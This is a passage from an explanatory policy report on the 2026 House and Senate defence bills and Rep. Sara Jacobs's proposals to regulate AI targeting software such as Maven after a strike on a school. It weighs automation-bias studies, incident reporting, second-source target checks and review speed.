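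Experiments give qualified support to the second premise, which is about human behaviour. Holbrook and colleagues, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), asked volunteers to tell enemies from civilians in a simulation where the images were hard to judge. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the volunteers could change their answers. They reversed themselves in most of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially.

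Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found a more complicated pattern in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice from a human or an AI during an identification task with a military setting. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among people with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could do more harm than good if it teaches officers what Maven can do without teaching them how it fails.

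Neither experiment tested trained targeting officers using Maven. Professionals may be more careful than volunteers, and they have colleagues and other intelligence to consult. They may also have much less time. The best evidence would come from the military's own operations. For example, the military could plant known errors in target lists during exercises and count how many the reviewers catch. The Minab investigation, which reportedly mentions overreliance on AI, could also help if the Pentagon published it.

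Several specialists share Jacobs's concern, though they offered opinions, not measurements. The Decoder reported that Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University, called the danger of offloading decisions to AI "a serious concern" and said the military was underinvesting in safeguards. In Sky News' *AI could be giving US lethal edge in Iran war*, an academic named Leslie warned of "rubber stamping", when operations move too fast for people to assess AI recommendations critically.

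Leslie warns about haste, which is a different problem from misplaced trust. An officer may doubt a recommendation and approve it anyway because 50 more are waiting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said the systems in Iran largely worked as programmed, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Training in how the software fails would help with over-trust but do little for an officer with ten seconds per target, who needs a shorter list, more colleagues or a minimum time for review.

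### Whether the existing rules are enough

The best reply to Jacobs is that the most important rules already apply, whatever tool an officer uses. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions and weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. NBC Palm Springs (2026) explained that they remain legally responsible for minimising civilian casualties regardless of what the software suggests. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with "the human operator and the chain of command".

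There are practical reasons not to write special rules for military AI. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI could be out of date within six months. Special rules might also weaken responsibility if officers treated a tool's certification as an excuse. Supporters of military AI told RTÉ that these systems could improve accountability because they hold large amounts of data that investigators could later audit.

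But command responsibility mostly determines who is accountable for a bad strike. It does not require a software company to display the age of the intelligence behind a target, or the Pentagon to measure how often reviewers overrule the software. Directive 3000.09 imposes comparable duties on the makers and testers of weapons, even though the law of war and the chain of command also apply to weapons. If those general rules are not sufficient for a missile that selects its own target, the Pentagon needs a better explanation of why they are sufficient for the software that fills the target list. Stanley's answers did not include one. Audits help only if the system keeps the right records and the Pentagon lets somebody examine them.

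In 1999, US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the targeting database was out of date. A participant in the investigation, writing in the Star-Telegram, recalled that lawyers, analysts and a chain of command were all in place at the time. The case complicates the argument for new rules, because a directive on AI would not have prevented the bombing. But the ordinary safeguards Stanley was relying on did not prevent it either. A faster system with equally old data gives the same kind of reviewers more chances to miss an error.

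Some rules on military AI exist outside Directive 3000.09. President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum set guardrails for AI, including testing, but it gave agencies broad discretion to waive them, according to the Brennan Center. A president can also undo such rules at will, as the June memorandum showed.

Jacobs was not the first in Congress to want rules that cover more than the weapon itself. *The Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation (AWARE) Act* (2024), from the Office of Sen. Welch, describes a bill that would have covered AI systems for targeting and decision support as well as weapons. Horowitz told NOTUS that the rewriting of Directive 3000.09 did not worry him much because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could make a difference by writing into law that humans are central to decisions about the use of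 force.

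## The legislation of June to December 2026

On June 4, 2026, the House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 NDAA by 44 votes to 12, according to Miller (2026), in *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. The bill included several provisions on AI and the Minab strike that Jacobs had worked for, but she voted against it.

Jacobs voted against the NDAA for reasons that had little to do with AI. In *Rep. Sara Jacobs Votes Against NDAA Due to Lack of Constraints* (2026), a statement from her office the next day, she objected to the bill's $1.15 trillion in spending when many Americans could not afford groceries. She also wanted limits on how President Trump used the military, and cited deployments to US cities, the strikes on Iran and his threat to send troops to polling places. She said she was proud of her own provisions, which stayed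 in the bill, but could not "in good conscience" support it without such limits.

### What Jacobs reports securing

Jacobs's statement lists five AI provisions. One would require the Pentagon's policies to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating any use of force that involves autonomous or AI-enabled systems. These could be three different people, such as a general who approves a target, a watch officer who supervises the attack and someone on a ship who can abort the missile. Commanders are already responsible under the law of war, but this provision would make it harder to claim after a bad strike that no particular person was responsible because everybody had approved it.

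Another provision would create a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, an idea Jacobs had first proposed in 2023. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May, contains an early text. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system does one of the following:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
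- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- seriously degrades the performance of a mission;
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm, even if it did not.

Staff would have to report incidents promptly to a designated official, who would decide whether each one needed a local, programme-level or Pentagon-wide response. In the most serious cases, the Pentagon would have to write a plan to correct the problem and confirm that any fixes were in place before it kept using the system. The draft would protect service members, civilian employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting in good faith. Congress would receive a report every year from 2027 to 2031.

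Jacobs also reports securing training to help operators "appropriately rely on, question, or override" AI outputs. The May draft mentioned only training in proportion to a mission's risks. The two remaining AI provisions would require common categories for AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms and require the Pentagon's new policies to comply with existing law on human involvement in nuclear launches.

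The provision on Minab is weaker than Jacobs's office described. The office said it would require the Pentagon to share its investigation with Congress and publish an unclassified version. But section 1089G of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in the text the committee sent to the full House in June, requires only "a report on the results", due 30 days after the investigation is complete. The Pentagon could comply with a short summary. Because the section sets no deadline for finishing the investigation, the Pentagon could also delay the report indefinitely by keeping the investigation open.

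The next section of the same bill concerns an attack on Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. It requires the Pentagon to report to Congress "all findings", any remedial actions and, in detail, how it investigated the attack. Similar wording for Minab, with a fixed date, would have served Jacobs's purpose better.

Finally, Jacobs lists a report on how combatant commanders are carrying out their civilian harm duties, including how many staff they have. No section title in the bill's table of contents matches this description, so the requirement may instead be in the committee report that accompanies the bill. Committees often use these reports to request information from the Pentagon, which usually follows such instructions although they are not law. The staffing numbers would be valuable after the cuts to civilian harm staff, but reporting them would not require a command to hire anyone.

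### Rules for software that helps choose targets

Directive 3000.09 does not cover platforms such as Maven, a gap Jacobs raised with Stanley in May. The broadest House provision would address this by giving the Pentagon a year to update its policies, including the directive, to cover AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The draft names systems for operational planning, target development, recommending attacks and "weaponeering" (choosing the munition for a target).

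The evidence on who wrote the language is mixed. It appeared in the May draft from the subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation, of which Jacobs is not a member, and Air & Space Forces Magazine attributed it to that subcommittee. However, Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) calls the whole section, now numbered 1524, a Jacobs provision.

In her statement, Jacobs claims credit for the naming of responsible humans, which is missing from the May draft, but not for the extension to targeting software. Most likely, the subcommittee drafted the extension and Jacobs then strengthened the section in the full committee. She may also have influenced the draft, because she had told Stanley five days before the date on the draft's AI pages that Maven could "materially shape" lethal outcomes. But the similar wording does not establish that she wrote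 it.

The draft requires the new policies to cover eight subjects, including approval, operator overrides, testing, audit trails and periodic review. The Pentagon would decide the rules on each subject. For example, the policies must contain "appropriate requirements for auditability", but the draft does not specify which records to keep or for how long, so a command that deleted its targeting logs after 30 days might still comply.

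The reporting requirement is firmer. The Pentagon would have to tell Congress twice a year through 2032 which systems and uses it had reviewed, and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. In March, the leaders of Jacobs's committee said they lacked a clear picture of military AI. These reports could give them one if the Pentagon describes the uses in enough detail.

### The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act

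On July 17 Jacobs joined Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, in introducing a separate bill on human control of autonomous weapons. *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill would guarantee that no such weapon could carry out an intentionally lethal strike without meaningful human involvement.

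The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has three main requirements. The Pentagon would have to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating each use of force. Any decision by the military to kill intentionally with a covered system would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". For five years, a commander or operator would also have to verify each target with a second source or with data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". Missile defences and other systems that intercept weapons fired at the United States or its forces would be exempt.

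The bill can be read to include or exclude decision-support software. Its main requirement applies to any use of force "involving an autonomous weapons system or artificial intelligence-enabled system". Maven is plainly enabled by AI, and a strike planned with it arguably involves it. But the bill does not define an AI-enabled system, and both the heading of its new section and its sponsors refer to AI-enabled "weapons systems". The verification rule applies to "any target of such system", which makes more sense for a drone than for a planning platform. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that the bill does not cover Maven.

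The operative text better supports the broader reading, but Congress could settle the matter by adopting the definition in the House NDAA. Congress could also tighten the second requirement. Because of the word "or", oversight alone appears to be enough, even if nobody approves the individual attack. That is less than Beyer promised when he said a human decision-maker would always remain in the loop.

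On August 31, Jacobs introduced another bill with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to create the incident-reporting programme as a separate law. Her office noted that the NDAA passed by the House on July 22 already included the same provision. The separate bill gives Jacobs a fallback if negotiators drop the provision, and a Republican co-sponsor may help her persuade them to keep it.

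### The Senate's version

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the NDAA on June 10, with more detailed AI rules than the House's. Arms Control Today reported that the rules largely follow a proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Section 1647 covers both autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. According to Just Security, commanders and operators must be able to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, and they must understand the situation in which they use the system.

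The Pentagon would sort systems into two tiers according to the human judgment needed to limit risks to its personnel and to civilians. It would review their design, test them in realistic conditions and review them again before fielding them. It would also keep a repository of failures and train personnel to question, override or disengage AI outputs.

Unlike the House version, the Senate NDAA contains outright prohibitions. It would ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and the use of lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. Senator Elissa Slotkin had proposed the same three bans in a bill that, unlike the Senate NDAA, let the Secretary of Defense waive the one on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances.

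### A school in an old database

Suppose an intelligence database lists a building as a barracks. The building was a barracks ten years ago but is now a school. Targeting software, working as its designers intended, finds the entry, ranks the building and proposes a missile. An officer looks at the screen for 30 seconds and approves the strike.

The proposals would affect this case in different ways:

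| Proposal | What it would change | What it would not change |
|---|---|---|
| Naming responsible humans | Investigators would know who authorised the strike and who could have stopped it. | The officer would know nothing more about the building. |
| Training operators to question outputs | The officer might ask how old the entry was. | The software might not show its age, and the officer might not have time to find out. |
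| Incident reporting | After the strike, other commands could learn of the problem and check their own lists. | The first school would still be hit, unless someone had reported a near miss earlier. |
| Pentagon policy on targeting software | The Pentagon could require the software to display the age of each entry and flag old ones. | The House language would not oblige it to choose those rules. |
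| Second-source check in the Human Authority Act | A recent image or the school's website could reveal the mistake before the strike. | Another old record could pass the check if a person had written it. |
| Report on the Minab investigation | The findings could show other commands how such a mistake happens. | It covers one past strike and has no fixed deadline. |
| Report on commanders' civilian harm duties | Congress could see whether the command had enough specialists to check for schools. | The command would not have to hire any. |

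The Senate's reviews and tests could also help if they included planted errors of this kind. A test that checked only whether the software retrieved and ranked the entries correctly would miss the problem.

The second-source check has the best chance of saving the school, but the bill does not require the second source to be recent or independent. Because an analyst, not AI, entered the old database record years ago, the officer could confirm that it matched the software's recommendation and comply with the law without learning anything new. Congress could fix this by requiring a source that was not used to produce the original recommendation and setting a maximum age for evidence about what a building is used for.

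Incident reporting has a similar difficulty, since the Pentagon might say that human error caused the deaths and that no AI incident had occurred. The draft's definition of a vulnerability could still cover such a case, because it includes a "systemic issue" in an AI system "or related component" that could create a safety risk. An outdated database that feeds the targeting software fits this definition fairly well. But staff would have to recognise it as an AI problem before they reported it, and the Pentagon could help by listing outdated data as an example in its guidance.

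### Gaps and possible costs

Just Security's analysis identifies several gaps in how the Senate bills it examined protect civilians. None systematically requires an assessment of an AI system's potential harm to civilians before the military deploys it. None provides for investigations of strikes in which AI contributed to civilian harm, and few require reporting of civilian harm or overreliance on the software. The bills also focus on the final decision to use force, although many mistakes are made earlier, when analysts develop a target.

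This last criticism applies less to the House language, which expressly covers target development. The criticism about investigations applies to both chambers' language. The Pentagon already has a procedure for assessing civilian harm, and Congress could require those assessments to examine what the software displayed and how the operator used it. Congress would also need to fund the people who do the assessments. Senator Mark Kelly's separate bill would at least require a civilian harm office within the Pentagon's policy office.

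The proposals also do little about speed. In a sworn declaration from June, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer stated that a government version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows. Those workflows helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. The average does not show how long any one review took, because many teams can work at once. At a hearing in Washington on September 16, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A law could require the Pentagon to record review times and show that it has enough reviewers for the number of targets.

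Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum", but that controls should not unnecessarily constrain useful tools. He expects the difficulty to be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves.

Bender is right that a fixed rule can outlast its purpose. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Those results would have justified a strict limit then, but they are a poor basis for restricting a system that has since improved. A rule could also lead to civilian deaths if it kept the military from using software that was better than analysts at spotting schools.

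The House language accounts for much of this. It calls for periodic reviews and procedures for fielding updated software quickly, and it does not require the Pentagon to suspend current operations while writing the policy. Another section of the May draft aims to put new AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of public release. The second-source rule in the Human Authority Act would expire after five years, and the Pentagon would have to report how much the Act had delayed or prevented the use of force.

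A basic check would not necessarily slow a campaign much. If each check took five minutes, 1,000 targets would require about 83 hours of work, or roughly one shift for ten people. Planners could check most fixed buildings before a war began. Moving targets are harder to check, and Congress might reasonably allow a faster procedure for a missile launcher that is about to fire. That exception would not cover a building that had stood in the same place for decades.

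Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that conventional planning brings together many specialists who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision. Additional reviewers may not solve that problem. An audit trail can show what data the software used and what it recommended, even if it cannot fully explain the recommendation. The data would probably be enough to explain a mistake like the one in the example.

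### Where the bills stand

As of early December, Congress does not appear to have passed a final NDAA. Negotiators from both chambers must agree on a single text, which the House and Senate must then approve before it goes to President Trump. Both versions address AI used in targeting, human responsibility, operator training and collecting reports on failures, so some form of these provisions has a good chance of surviving. The details are less certain, because negotiators could keep the Senate's tests and prohibitions along with the House's protections for people who report problems, or settle for a general instruction to update Pentagon policy.

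The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. If the Human Authority Act and the separate incident-reporting bill expire, Jacobs and her co-sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so they will control the Armed Services Committee when the new Congress begins. They will choose its chair, schedule its hearings and write the first draft of the next House NDAA. Jacobs had only about five minutes for questions in May, but a Democratic chair could devote a full hearing to Maven and call officials from the policy office, to which Stanley and Michael had deferred.

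The majority will also be able to subpoena the Minab investigation, the targeting logs and the staffing figures that Jacobs and her colleagues requested in their letters. The Pentagon could still resist or insist on classified briefings, and a court fight could take months. Trump could veto new limits on military AI, and Democrats would need Republican votes to override him. They could put the limits in the NDAA, which presidents rarely veto, but Jacobs would again have to decide whether to vote for a defence bill she otherwise opposed.
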